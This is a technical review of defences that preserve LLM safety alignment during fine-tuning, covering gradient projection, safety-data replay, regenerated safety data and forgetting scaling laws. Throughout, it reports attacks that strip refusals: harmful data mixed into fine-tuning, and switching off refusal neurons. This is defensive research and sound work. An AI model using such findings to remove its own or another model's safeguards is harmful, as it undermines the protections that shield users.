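Gradient projection deals with direction. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad* (the paper whose subtitle is *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*), apply it as follows, where g_c is the gradient on the user's data and g_s the gradient on safety data:

1. Compute g_c and g_s on separate batches.
2. If g_c·g_s is negative, replace g_c with g_c − (g_c·g_s / ‖g_s‖²)·g_s, which removes the part of g_c that opposes g_s.
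3. Update the model with g_c + ρ·g_s, where ρ sets the weight of the safety gradient.

Suppose a model has two parameters, a capability gradient of (3, −1) and a safety gradient of (0, 1). The gradients conflict because their inner product is −1. A weighted average with 95% on capability gives (2.85, −0.90), and a step against that gradient raises the safety loss. The safety loss stops rising only when safety gets 50% of the weight, which gives (1.5, 0). Projection removes the part of the capability gradient that conflicts with safety, leaving (3, 0), and adding the safety term with ρ = 1 then gives (3, 1).

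The table compares these updates with two related methods. PCGrad, the older general method that SafeGrad adapts, projects both gradients and adds the results. NeuronGuard, a newer defence, corrects one of the two gradients, chosen at random. The last two columns show how much each loss falls, to a first approximation, for a step of size 1.

| Rule | Combined gradient | Fall in safety loss | Fall in capability loss |
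|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5 average | (2.85, −0.90) | −0.90 | 9.45 |
| 50/50 average | (1.5, 0) | 0 | 4.5 |
| Projection, before the safety term | (3, 0) | 0 | 9 |
| SafeGrad, ρ = 1 | (3, 1) | 1 | 8 |
| PCGrad | (3.3, 0.9) | 0.9 | 9 |
| NeuronGuard, capability gradient corrected | (3, 1) | 1 | 8 |
| NeuronGuard, safety gradient corrected | (3.3, −0.1) | −0.1 | 10 |

Projection seems to preserve twice as much capability learning as the 50/50 average, but (3, 0) and (1.5, 0) point the same way, so doubling the learning rate would make them equal. Adam would remove most of the difference anyway. What projection really does is choose a safety weight. When the gradients conflict, SafeGrad's update equals

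g_c + (λ + ρ)·g_s, with λ = −g_c·g_s / ‖g_s‖²

In this example λ is 1, so SafeGrad with ρ = 1 takes the same step as an ordinary sum with a safety weight of 2. Unlike that fixed weight, λ changes from one update to the next.

Projection matters most when the safety gradient is much shorter than the capability gradient. If the two are equally long and their cosine is −0.05, the formula gives a λ of only 0.05, which barely changes a safety weight of 1. With the same cosine and a safety gradient a twentieth as long as the capability gradient, λ is 1. Projection therefore protects a model that is already safe and has a short safety gradient. With a fixed weight, the safety loss could rise until the safety gradient was long enough to counteract the capability gradient.

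When the safety and capability gradients don't conflict, projection does not correct a difference in their lengths. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026), which studies a model that both interprets and generates images, notes that PCGrad reduces to plain averaging when gradients are nearly at right angles. When gradients do conflict, PCGrad still favours the longer one. In the table, the capability loss falls ten times as much as the safety loss because the capability gradient's squared length is 10 and the safety gradient's is 1. *Tackling Failure Modes of PINNs and PIKANs Using Conflict-Free Gradients* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, proves that this bias is quadratic in gradient length and removes it by rescaling the two projected gradients to equal length.

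Adam can also undo the protection. Suppose the safety gradient is (1, 1) and the capability gradient after projection is (3.5, −3.5), so their inner product is zero. If Adam doubles the step in the second parameter because that parameter's recent gradients were small, the update becomes (3.5, −7) and the safety loss rises. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) acknowledges that its theory covers plain gradient steps, while its experiments use AdamW.

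### SafeGrad and NeuronGuard

Yi and colleagues designed SafeGrad for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data, some of which may be harmful. They fine-tuned three assistants on 1,000 customer examples, most of them from an ordinary task such as judging whether a film review was positive. SafeGrad also uses 100 trusted safety examples, and its safety loss keeps the model's token probabilities on them close to those of the original, safe model.

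The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) of Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 harmful prompts after training on the film reviews.

| Method | 5% harmful data | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9% | 53.0% | 53.8% |
| 100 safety examples mixed in | 3.1% | 24.2% | 37.5% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.3% | 4.2% |

Models fine-tuned with SafeGrad averaged 93.7% accuracy on the reviews, against 94.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. SafeGrad kept the average attack success rate at 2.9% for Llama 3 8B and 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B. When only 5% of the data were harmful, mixing in safety examples worked just as well.

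The measured conflict explains part of this pattern. With harmless customer data, the cosine between the two gradients was 0.02. It fell to −0.05 when a quarter of the data were harmful and to −0.16 when all of them were. Even cosines this small matter when safety has little weight. With a 1% safety share and gradients of equal length, a cosine of 0.02 would make the safety loss fall three times as fast as the safety examples alone would, and a cosine of −0.05 would make it rise.

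The capability data in the invented mixture contain no deliberately harmful answers, so projection might have little to correct. However, a cosine measured on film reviews may not apply to a mixture of mathematics, code and chat, and harmless data sometimes make models less safe.

It is also unclear how much of SafeGrad's success comes from projection. With 20% harmful data, mixing in the safety examples gave an attack success rate of 32.7%. SafeGrad with an ordinary SFT safety loss reduced it to 11.7%, and matching the original model's probabilities instead reduced it to 4.4%. But switching from simple mixing to SafeGrad also gave the safety data more weight. In the simple mixture, safety examples made up 9% of the data, and training used each one ten times. SafeGrad computes a safety gradient at every update and weights it equally with the gradient from the user's data. If its safety batches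 also held ten examples, training used each safety example about 100 times.

NeuronGuard, by Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), defends against a different attack, in which someone with a model's weights switches off the small set of neurons that refusal can depend on. Every 200 updates, NeuronGuard finds the 5% of neurons in each layer that best indicate a harmful request. It then trains the model to refuse even when those neurons are set to zero, which spreads refusal over more of the network. When the gradients for this safety objective and the user's task conflict, NeuronGuard randomly chooses which of the two gradients to project.

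When Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on film reviews, NeuronGuard kept the attack success rate between 0% and 4% under six attacks, compared with 15% to 89% without a defence. The table shows the results of changing how Gao and colleagues handled conflicts.

| Treatment of conflicts | Task accuracy | ASR, five jailbreak attacks | ASR, neurons switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 59% | 10–15% | 80% |
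| Both gradients projected | 66% | 6–17% | 22% |
| One gradient projected, chosen at random | 92% | 0–1% | 4% |

This is the strongest evidence for projection in the safety experiments, though the size of the effect is puzzling. The task has two possible answers, so 59% is not far above guessing. SafeGrad's test model scored about 94% on the same task when safety examples were mixed in without projection. NeuronGuard's demanding safety objective may have caused the low score, in which case a smaller safety weight could have prevented it. Gao and colleagues varied that weight from 0.5 to 2, but only with projection.

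They say that correcting either gradient lets both objectives make progress without opposing each other. The last row of the two-parameter table is a counterexample, because the uncorrected capability gradient still increases the safety loss after the rule corrects the safety gradient. In that example, safety improves on average over the two random choices, but single updates can harm it.

Neither set of experiments measured over-refusal, and projection between safety and capability gradients might not reduce it. If the safety data includes both refusals and helpful answers to harmless prompts that look harmful, averaging their gradients can hide a conflict between the two. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) treats harmful, ordinary harmless and over-refused prompts as three separate objectives. It finds that the link between refusing harmful prompts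 and refusing harmless ones may not produce a negative inner product, so PCGrad can miss it.

### Limiting which parameters change

A developer can also avoid conflict by restricting safety training to certain parameters. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, do this for attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Before training, they give each head a conflict score:

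C = (1 − cos(g_s, g_c))/2 · exp(H_capability − H_safety)

The first factor is large when the two gradients oppose each other in that head. The second compares how much performance changes on general questions and on harmful prompts when the head is switched off, with each change expressed as a rank from 0 to 1. A head with a cosine of −0.2 between the gradients and ranks of 0.9 for capability and 0.2 for safety scores 1.21. A head with a cosine of 0.2 and the ranks reversed scores 0.20.

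They then trained only the quarter of heads with the lowest scores, using 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmless prompts. Each cell below gives the average score on four capability tests, then the average percentage of attacks resisted.

| Heads trained | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
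| Random quarter | 57.8 / 94.4 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 30.9 / 66.1 |
| Highest-conflict quarter | 56.0 / 91.8 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 19.3 / 70.2 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |
| All, with PCGrad | 59.7 / 89.8 | 74.1 / 77.0 | 38.6 / 58.9 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter, with PCGrad | 64.8 / 89.7 | 74.2 / 80.4 | 36.5 / 65.4 |

Training low-conflict heads preserved more capability than training high-conflict ones in all three models, but much of the benefit came from training fewer heads. For Llama, training a random quarter of the heads recovered 21 points, compared with 24.6 for the lowest-conflict quarter, and the model with randomly chosen heads resisted slightly more attacks.

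The run that trained all heads is a weak baseline because its data contained no ordinary mathematics or general questions. In that run, Llama's score on school mathematics fell from 87.4% to 20.8%, partly because it stopped writing out its reasoning. The PCGrad runs had an advantage because they used 500 general-knowledge questions to compute a capability gradient. Adding those questions, or some worked solutions, to the baseline's training data would have made the comparison fairer.

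Cai and colleagues trained only one type of matrix in each attention head, so the method remains untested on the rest of the network, including the layers that hold most of the parameters. Scoring a head takes about a minute, so scoring all 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B would take about 17 hours on one processor. The scores could also become outdated, because conflicts might move to other heads once training starts.

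Training safety in a separate adapter is simpler. With LoRA, the adapter is a small correction ΔW to a frozen weight matrix W₀. Mou and colleagues argue that safety training with LoRA causes little damage because ΔW mostly acts in directions that W₀ uses little. Their measurements support this, and ΔW overlapped less with W₀ when trained on safety data than on code or financial data.

Mou and colleagues trained an adapter on their 4,000 jailbreak examples alone, which reduced Llama 3.1 8B's attack success rate (ASR) on WildJailbreak from 18.3% to 0.45%. Its MMLU score fell by only 1 point and its mathematics score by 0.2. Mistral 7B's ASR fell from 56.7% to 7.2%, but its MMLU score fell by 3.5 points. They also added the jailbreaks in three rounds, as a developer might after finding new attacks. Llama's ASR fell to 10.8%, 5.8% and then 1.5%, while its score for open-ended answers fell from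 7.43 to 7.16 out of 10.

For the invented mixture, a developer could train on the 297,000 capability examples first and then train an adapter on only the 3,000 safety examples, so that the two datasets don't compete within a run. The adapter could still teach the model to refuse too much, so harmless examples that resemble harmful requests would matter even more. If the developer releases the weights, merging the adapter into them would at least stop users from removing the safety training by leaving out the adapter file.

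### Whether a tuned fixed weight does as well

In 2022, researchers used two large comparisons on ordinary multi-task problems to argue that much simpler training often works as well as gradient balancing.

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) tests training on an equally weighted sum of the task losses with standard regularisation. No specialised multi-task method consistently beat this approach on image tasks and simulated robot control. The paper suggests that the specialised methods help mainly by delaying overfitting, which early stopping and weight penalties also do. It also proves that PCGrad amounts to changing the loss weights at every update, which generalises the λ in SafeGrad.

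In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained models to translate from English into two languages and varied the weights that set how often training drew each language. The results formed a curve of the best available trade-offs between the two languages. Five specialised optimisation methods, including PCGrad, reached points on that curve but never beat it, and the weights they gave each language hardly changed during most runs.

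One of the language pairs tested closely matches the case of scarce safety data, with 40.9 million French examples and 610,000 Romanian ones (1.5% of the total). Sampling Romanian at a fixed rate of about 30% gave the best test results for both languages. The specialised methods weighted the two languages nearly equally and did significantly worse on new text.

Xin and colleagues also found a likely source of false gains. Trying only three widely spaced learning rates caused six to seven times as much variation in the results as changing the random seed. A new method can therefore appear to beat an old one just because the old one was trained with a poor learning rate.

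The safety experiments don't resolve this objection. Yi and colleagues varied ρ only when using projection, and their baselines didn't include a weighted sum with a tuned safety weight. Gao and colleagues tested training without projection at only one weight. Cai and colleagues didn't include a weighted sum of safety and capability losses in their comparisons.

Recent tests on language models have had mixed results. *GRAIN* (2026) compares LoRA with and without PCGrad on four models and two tasks, using ten random seeds. PCGrad had the higher average in six of eight comparisons, although some differences were tiny. It raised Qwen 14B's mathematics score from 82.9% to 86.4% but lowered Qwen 7B's score on medical questions from 72.6% to 66.4%. These runs projected gradients between random groups of examples, not between safety and capability data.

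*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) provides some evidence for handling conflicts explicitly. Its method combines gradients from several preference losses while respecting weights that the user chooses. The paper reports better trade-offs than other preference methods on summarisation and safety across several model families. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) reports that its adaptive weights reduce interference between objectives, but only match fixed weights when the objectives already improve together. This suggests using such methods only after measuring a conflict.

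Fixed weights have drawbacks too. *AutoScale* (2025) notes that they often match specialised methods, but that finding good ones takes several training runs. In theory, some trade-offs are also impossible to reach with any fixed weight. *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025) trained on image and chemistry tasks using weights that adaptive methods had chosen, but held them constant. The results could be as good as those of the adaptive methods, but they sometimes varied more between runs.

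No published test seems to compare projection with a tuned fixed weight when safety data are about 1% of a fine-tuning mixture. A fixed weight is the better first choice because the Romanian result shows that simple sampling can work at a similar imbalance. The case for projection is stronger when customers supply the data, since the amount of harmful material, and therefore the best weight, may vary between customers.

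### Compute, memory and noise

When Xin and colleagues computed separate gradients, training slowed from about 12 updates a second to 5. With a plain weighted sum, they could train a model four times as deep at close to that slower speed, and the deeper model did better on both languages. The slowdown can grow with the number of objectives. In one experiment by Kurin and colleagues with 40 tasks, PCGrad was about 35 times slower than a plain sum.

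Safety training usually needs only two gradients. Yi and colleagues measured GPU memory multiplied by time and found that SafeGrad with an ordinary safety loss used about twice as much as plain fine-tuning (14.4 against 7.3 gigabyte-hours). Matching the original model's probabilities raised this to 27.7 gigabyte-hours, because the original model also has to process every safety example.

Storing a second gradient for all the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. For a LoRA adapter with 20 million parameters, it takes 40 megabytes. If the software processes a batch in pieces, it should add up each group's gradients over the whole batch and project once, just before the update.

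Noise in the safety gradient is a bigger difficulty for the invented mixture. Over a quarter of ordinary batches contain no safety examples, so projection would need slots reserved for them in each batch. Even then, the gradient from a few examples may point in quite a different direction from the average safety gradient. Suppose the true cosine between the capability and safety gradients is −0.05, and the value measured on single safety examples has a standard deviation of 0.2. The measured cosine would be positive, hiding the conflict, about 40% of the time with one example, 18% with 13 examples, and almost never with 128.

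False alarms would also be common. If the true cosine were 0.02, as Yi and colleagues measured on harmless data, a single example would wrongly indicate a conflict 46% of the time. Each false alarm would do little harm, because projecting at a measured cosine of −0.2 removes only 4% of the expected fall in the capability loss, but a missed conflict leaves safety unprotected for that update.

To compare the approaches fairly, a developer could reserve 13 safety slots in every batch and train with fixed safety weights of 1, 2 and 5, then with projection at ρ = 1. The developer should try the same learning rates for each method and measure both ASR and over-refusal. Logging λ during the projection run is also useful. If λ stays roughly constant, adding its average to ρ gives a fixed weight that will probably work as well with less compute. If λ jumps on certain batches, the developer should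 read the capability examples in them, because some may contain harmful answers that should be removed.

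## Replaying safety data when training continues

Companies often take a model that already refuses harmful requests and train it further on mathematics, chemistry or their customers' data. If the new data contain no safety examples, the training loss doesn't change when the model stops refusing, so the run doesn't correct it. Replay mixes some of the earlier safety data into the new run. A few per cent is often enough, but badly chosen examples can leave a model less safe than no replay would.

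### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that later training removes safety sooner than other abilities because, when it disturbs a model, the model moves back towards whatever it learned from the most data. They call this tendency elasticity.

Their theorem treats a language model as a program for compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can also encode it in few bits. Take a large dataset D₁, such as pretraining text, a small dataset D₂, such as safety data, and an even smaller set of new data D₃. Write k for |D₁|/|D₂| and l for |D₃|/|D₂|, and let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses the two older datasets. As the new data grow,

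dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

where Θ means "proportional to, up to a constant factor". The fit to each older dataset therefore changes in inverse proportion to its size. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further:

|D₁| · Δ₁ = |D₂| · Δ₂

Here Δ is the change in KL divergence between the model and each dataset, and the dataset's size corresponds to the spring's stiffness.

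In the invented mixture, 178 million capability tokens outnumber the 180,000 refusal tokens by about 990 to 1. If further training raised the capability loss by 0.0005 per token, then by the spring rule the refusal loss would rise by about 0.5 per token. No capability test would detect the rise in capability loss, but the rise in refusal loss would lower the typical probability of a refusal token from 95% to 58%.

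The factor of 990 is less secure than it looks. The proof assumes that the probabilities of different texts follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few values are far larger than the rest, with the same shape parameter α for every dataset. The constant hidden in Θ depends on α. According to the expressions in the proof, the ratio between the two changes is

(k + α²) / (α² − 1)

For k = 990, this is about 331 when α is 2, 11 when α is 10, and 2 when α is 30. The proof assumes α is large.

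The direction of the change is uncertain too. Ji and colleagues define γ as a constant minus the code length, so the increase they derive would mean a better fit to both older datasets, but they interpret it as a worse fit. The theorem also assumes that the three datasets are independent, meaning that the new data do not contradict the safety data.

### Why a network is not an ideal compressor

A bigger problem is that the theorem's model compresses all three datasets jointly, so the order of training makes no difference, and 100 new examples hardly change the combined data, which includes the pretraining text. In fine-tuning, the network trains only on the new data, and every update can change parameters that refusals depend on. In Guo and colleagues' runs on Llama 3.1 8B, 100 everyday instructions sharply raised the attack success rate (ASR) and ten safety examples undid the rise, though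 neither set would have had much effect on a joint compressor.

Ji and colleagues did train in sequence, but on data that directly opposed the earlier training. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Safety fell steeply at first and then levelled off. It fell faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining, which fits the spring analogy because more pretraining makes the first spring stiffer.

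Models that had trained on more safe answers lost their safety faster and ended up less safe, which also fits poorly with the theorem's implication that a larger safety dataset should make behaviour harder to change. Ji and colleagues found a similar reversal outside safety when they trained models to write negative film reviews and then trained them on positive ones.

The theorem is a reason to watch small datasets closely, but we can't use it to predict how much safety a model will lose after training on chemistry or code.

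### Replaying the original examples

Minder and colleagues tested replay on their 3-billion-parameter models, which had already learned to refuse from 300,000 conversations, 10% of them safety data. They trained these models further on 60,000 examples from a chemistry education dataset. The attack success rate (ASR) on a set of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. When they added 3,000 safety examples from the original mixture, making up 4.8% of the combined data, ASR stayed at about 2% for every model. Replay also restored most of what the models had lost on the tests of written values and moral dilemmas.

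The models had already trained on the replayed examples. If only the lifetime total mattered, as it does for a joint compressor, replay would have had little effect, because it raised the safety share of all the fine-tuning data only from 8.3% to 9.1%. But it raised the share within the chemistry run from zero to 4.8%. The composition of the current run seems to matter far more than the model's whole history.

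The earlier gradient arithmetic suggests how so few examples can hold safety in place. Suppose the new data's gradient g_c conflicts slightly with the safety gradient g_s. With N_c new examples and N_s replayed ones, the two influences on the safety loss balance when

‖g_s‖ = (N_c/N_s) · |cos| · ‖g_c‖

where cos is the cosine between the gradients. If it is −0.01, then 60,000 chemistry examples and 3,000 safety examples balance when the safety gradient is a fifth as long as the chemistry gradient. A safe model starts with a shorter safety gradient than that, so its safety slips a little, the gradient grows, and the replayed examples begin to push back. With only 600 replayed examples, safety would keep slipping until the two gradients were equally long. Without replay there is no balance point at all.

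This was one experiment on small models, with one new subject and one amount of replay. The main results also leave out over-refusal after the chemistry training, so it's unclear whether the models trained with replayed safety data had become more cautious with harmless requests.

### Regenerating missing safety data

Someone who fine-tunes another developer's model usually can't get the original safety data. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, have the model produce a replacement:

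1. The model writes requests about chosen kinds of harm, then answers them.
2. Filters remove requests that are trivial, garbled, repetitive or off-topic.
3. A separate safety classifier finds unsafe answers.
4. The researchers replace those answers with safe ones and keep the examples.
5. Fine-tuning mixes the results with the new task data, by default at a 10% share of examples.

They fine-tuned four assistants on five tasks, including mathematics and medical questions, and compared this method with two public safety datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails. The table gives the average percentage of test prompts that produced a harmful answer.

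| Model | No safety data | BeaverTails | Aegis | GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.0% | 14.0% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.3% | 31.6% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16.4% | 42.2% | 11.8% | 10.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.5% | 43.4% | 12.8% | 13.7% |

Of the four models, only OLMo 2 has public safety data from its original training, and replaying that data gave 0.6%, about the same as replaying the regenerated data. Task accuracy usually changed by less than a percentage point, although Mistral's score on a pronoun-resolution test fell from 82.4% to 73.1%.

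For Llama, almost all of the benefit came from correcting unsafe answers. Replaying the model's raw answers reduced the rate of harmful answers only from 6.3% to 5.9%. Removing the unsafe answers reduced it to 5.0%, and rewriting them as safe answers reduced it to 0.6%. So besides restoring lost behaviour, the method finds requests that the model was already handling badly and teaches it to refuse them. Fang and colleagues measured only harmful answers and task accuracy, so they would not have noticed any increase in over-refusal.

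### Why more safety data can make a model less safe

Adding more of the regenerated data didn't always help. When Fang and colleagues varied the safety share from 0% to 30%, harmful answers were generally rarest at around 10% and often became more common again by 30%. After training on school mathematics, Llama's rate of harmful answers on one set of jailbreaks was 0.9% at a 10% share and 8.1% at 30%. After training on competition mathematics, the rates were 0.6% and 4.5%.

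Even a 1% share of BeaverTails data did harm. *DataRx* reports experiments on seven tasks with one safety example for every 100 task examples, or about 70 to 100 safety examples per run. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR).

| Safety examples | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
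| BeaverTails, refusals spread over kinds of harm | 27.9% | 22.7% | 71.7% |
| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

The most likely explanation for the BeaverTails result is that too few of the dataset's "safety" answers are refusals. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and only half of the "safety" answers are refusals, imitating those answers teaches the model to refuse less, and a larger share of them teaches it faster. In a separate test with school mathematics as the main task, ASR rose as the share of BeaverTails grew. Keeping only the refusals removed most of the damage for Llama and Qwen, which supports this explanation.

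The DataRx method goes further by comparing each target answer with the one that the model currently gives. It first averages the model's internal states over 100 refusals and over 100 harmful answers, to get a refusal centre and a compliance centre at every layer. For a request and answer with internal state h, the refusal score is

s = cos(h, refusal centre) − cos(h, compliance centre)

averaged over all layers. An example's rank depends on s for the dataset's answer minus s for the model's own answer. Examples rank highest when the model complies and the dataset refuses. They rank low if the model already refuses, or if the dataset's answer is no safer than the model's. This favours the same kind of hard case that made the difference in the GR-SAP experiment.

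Bad answers are a weaker explanation for GR-SAP's curve, because a classifier had checked the answers. Fang and colleagues suggest that too much extra data adds noise and blurs the model's safety boundaries. Minder and colleagues saw no such reversal when they tested safety shares up to 60%, although their models were learning to refuse for the first time.

A shortage of hard cases could also produce the curve. GR-SAP aims for half of its safety examples to be hard cases, which the model first answered unsafely, but unsafe answers are usually less than 10% of what the model generates. Suppose a run uses 7,500 examples and only 400 hard cases are available. If safety data makes up 10% of the run, 375 of the 750 safety examples can be hard. At 30%, only 400 of 2,250 can be, so hard cases fall from 50% to 18% of the safety data. The rest are the model's unchanged answers, some of which help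 with requests that merely touch on a dangerous subject. Raising the share of safety data while keeping half of it hard would test this explanation.

More Aegis data sometimes raised the attack success rate (ASR), so a developer can't assume that doubling the replay data is safer. The data's narrow coverage may explain the increase. In the DataRx experiments, lower ASR also generally came with more over-refusal on XSTest.

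### When substitute data protect a model

Chen and colleagues analyse what happens when a developer replaces the original safety data with a substitute. They define the safety gap as the extra loss on the original safety data compared with a perfect fit. After training with weight λ on the substitute, the gap is at most a sum of terms proportional to

- 1/λ;
- the distance between the original and substitute requests;
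- the distance between the original and substitute answers, measured in two ways.

The first term is proportional to 1/λ, which falls from 9 at a 10% safety share to 2.3 at 30%. The other terms don't shrink as the share grows, so a larger share can't make up for poor substitute data.

The KL divergence, one of the two measures of distance between answers, penalises missing refusals heavily. Suppose 99% of the answers to a certain kind of request in the original data are refusals. If we count only whether an answer refuses or complies, the divergence is about 0.02 when 95% of the substitute's answers are refusals, 0.64 when 50% are, and 2.2 when 10% are.

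Their experiment supports the point about answers, although it used general instructions instead of safety data. They compared two substitutes that contained the same requests but different answers. GPT-4, which had written the original answers, also wrote the answers in one substitute, and an older model wrote those in the other. The substitute with GPT-4's answers left a smaller gap at every positive λ they tried.

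Regenerated data can work well partly because it resembles the original safety data more closely than public datasets do. On a scale from 0 to 1, GR-SAP's answers scored 0.65 for similarity to OLMo 2's original safety answers, while three public datasets averaged 0.24. Its requests scored 0.46, compared with an average of 0.29 for the public datasets. Fang and colleagues call the remaining difference in requests minimal, but 0.46 is well short of a match.

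The bound can't explain the U-shaped curves, because it only falls or levels off as λ grows. It describes where training would end up if it ran to the optimum, and doesn't account for the model starting out safe. With no replay, the bound is infinite, but OLMo 2 gave harmful answers to only 1% of prompts.

A second result from Chen and colleagues does take the starting point into account. If fine-tuning keeps the parameters within a distance ε of the aligned model, the safety gap grows by at most L·ε, where L measures how sharply the safety loss can change near that model. Constraining the parameters this way requires no safety data, but in their experiments it limited learning of the new task more than mixing in substitute data did.

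### Learning rate and parameter averaging

If distance from the aligned model matters, some of the safety loss may come from training settings that move the parameters further than necessary. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that such settings cause much of the loss. When they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on Dolly, a set of everyday instructions, the attack success rate on AdvBench reached 16.0%. Tuning the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs reduced it to 4.6% without any safety examples, compared with 4.8% for simple replay.

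The same treatment left more harm in the other two models they compared.

| Training on Dolly | Llama 2 7B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Phi-3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings | 16.0% | 63.5% | 49.0% |
| Tuned settings | 4.6% | 13.3% | 18.3% |
| Replay with gradient projection | 0.6% | 2.5% | 4.6% |
| Parameter averaging | 2.5% | 3.1% | 1.5% |

Tuning was less effective against jailbreaks, reducing the attack success rate against Llama on WildJailbreak only from 57.5% to 48.9%. Llama's score on harmless prompts written like jailbreaks also fell from 80.5% to 74.8%, so some of the apparent safety may be over-refusal.

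In the DataRx experiments, raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.0002 made safety much worse in all three models but improved accuracy on most of the tasks. "Poor settings" may therefore also be the wrong description, because a developer who chose settings by task accuracy alone would often pick the less safe ones. Mistral lost a good deal of safety even at the lower rate.

The choice of data also matters. Kim and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 0% with 15,000 examples from Orca, which contains longer explanations, and 16.0% with a similar amount of Dolly data.

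In another experiment, random noise was added to a safe model's parameters. At a certain noise level, the model was no longer safe, though its general performance was declining only slowly. A model can therefore still score well on general tests after it has lost the ability to refuse harmful requests.

Parameter averaging keeps a running average θ̄ of the parameters θ during training:

θ̄ ← η·θ̄ + (1−η)·θ

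Kim and colleagues got their best balance with η = 0.25. But under this formula, the original model's weight in the average falls to about one in a million after ten updates, so the rule as printed doesn't explain how the average preserves the original model's safety. Mixing the finished model with the original one is easier to interpret:

θ_mixed = (1−w)·θ_finished + w·θ_original

In tests of this kind of merging, giving more weight to the original model lowered the attack success rate (ASR), while general performance stayed fairly steady. A developer can try several values of the merging weight w without retraining.

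Training at a low learning rate is slow. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that once the rate is low enough, halving it roughly doubles the number of updates needed without reducing forgetting any further. With replay, their models could train at a high rate and reach the same loss on the new data much faster, with little forgetting. The models had 6 million parameters and learned English and then Spanish, so the results are only indirect evidence about refusals in large models.

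Their one test on a larger assistant compared two ways of using replayed text. They trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and replayed general text from another model's pretraining data. Ordinary next-token training on that text made the model forget more than training without replay did. When they instead penalised changes in the model's token probabilities on that text, measured by KL divergence from the original model, forgetting almost disappeared. Next-token training probably taught the model a new style of text, while the KL penalty only kept its predictions close to the original model's.

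The KL penalty also worked on text that the model had generated from only a start-of-text marker. But that text consisted of articles and code, and Marek and colleagues measured forgetting with general-knowledge tests, so protecting refusals would probably require harmful requests in the replayed data. A KL penalty might make noisy safety data less damaging, since the target would be the safe model's own probabilities rather than the dataset's answer. But it would also preserve any unsafe behaviour in the original model, so hard cases need corrected answers and an ordinary SFT loss.

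A model's capacity limits how well replay can work, whatever the learning rate. Marek and colleagues found that small models trained on very large amounts of text had little spare capacity and had to overwrite old knowledge to learn anything new. If stronger replay keeps the new task's loss from falling far enough, the model may be close to its capacity limit.

### Scaling laws for forgetting

Developers who replay general text can estimate in advance how much they need. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text and measured how much the loss on pretraining text rose. Their results follow

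L_after = L_before + A·D^β / ((1 + B·p)·N)^α + E

where D is the number of fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of parameters and p is the sampling probability of pretraining data. The constants A, B, E, α and β depend on the new subject. Forgetting grows with the amount of new data and shrinks with model size, and replay acts as if it made the model larger by a factor of 1 + B·p.

The table shows the factor by which replay reduces the middle term (the part of forgetting that depends on D, N and p), calculated from the fitted constants.

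| New data | B | α | 1% replay | 5% replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 287 | 0.53 | 2.0 times smaller | 4.3 times smaller |
| arXiv papers | 544 | 0.74 | 4.0 times smaller | 12 times smaller |
| GitHub code | 1,512 | 0.61 | 5.5 times smaller | 14 times smaller |
| Mathematics exercises | 9,135 | 0.74 | 28 times smaller | 93 times smaller |

Replay helped most when the new data differed most from the pretraining text. Replaying 1% was usually enough to prevent most forgetting, and it barely affected the loss on the new subject. The constant E, about 0.05 to 0.06, remains even with replay. Bethune and colleagues attribute it partly to restarting training at a higher learning rate than pretraining ended with.

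A small replay pool can become less effective when its text is repeated too often. A separate test on arXiv papers kept replay at 1% and varied the stock of pretraining text from 32,000 to 3.2 million tokens. Short runs needed very little of this text, but in long runs the model saw the same text many times, overfitted to it and forgot more of the other pretraining data. A developer who replays the hypothetical mixture's 180,000 refusal tokens through several later rounds of training faces the same risk.

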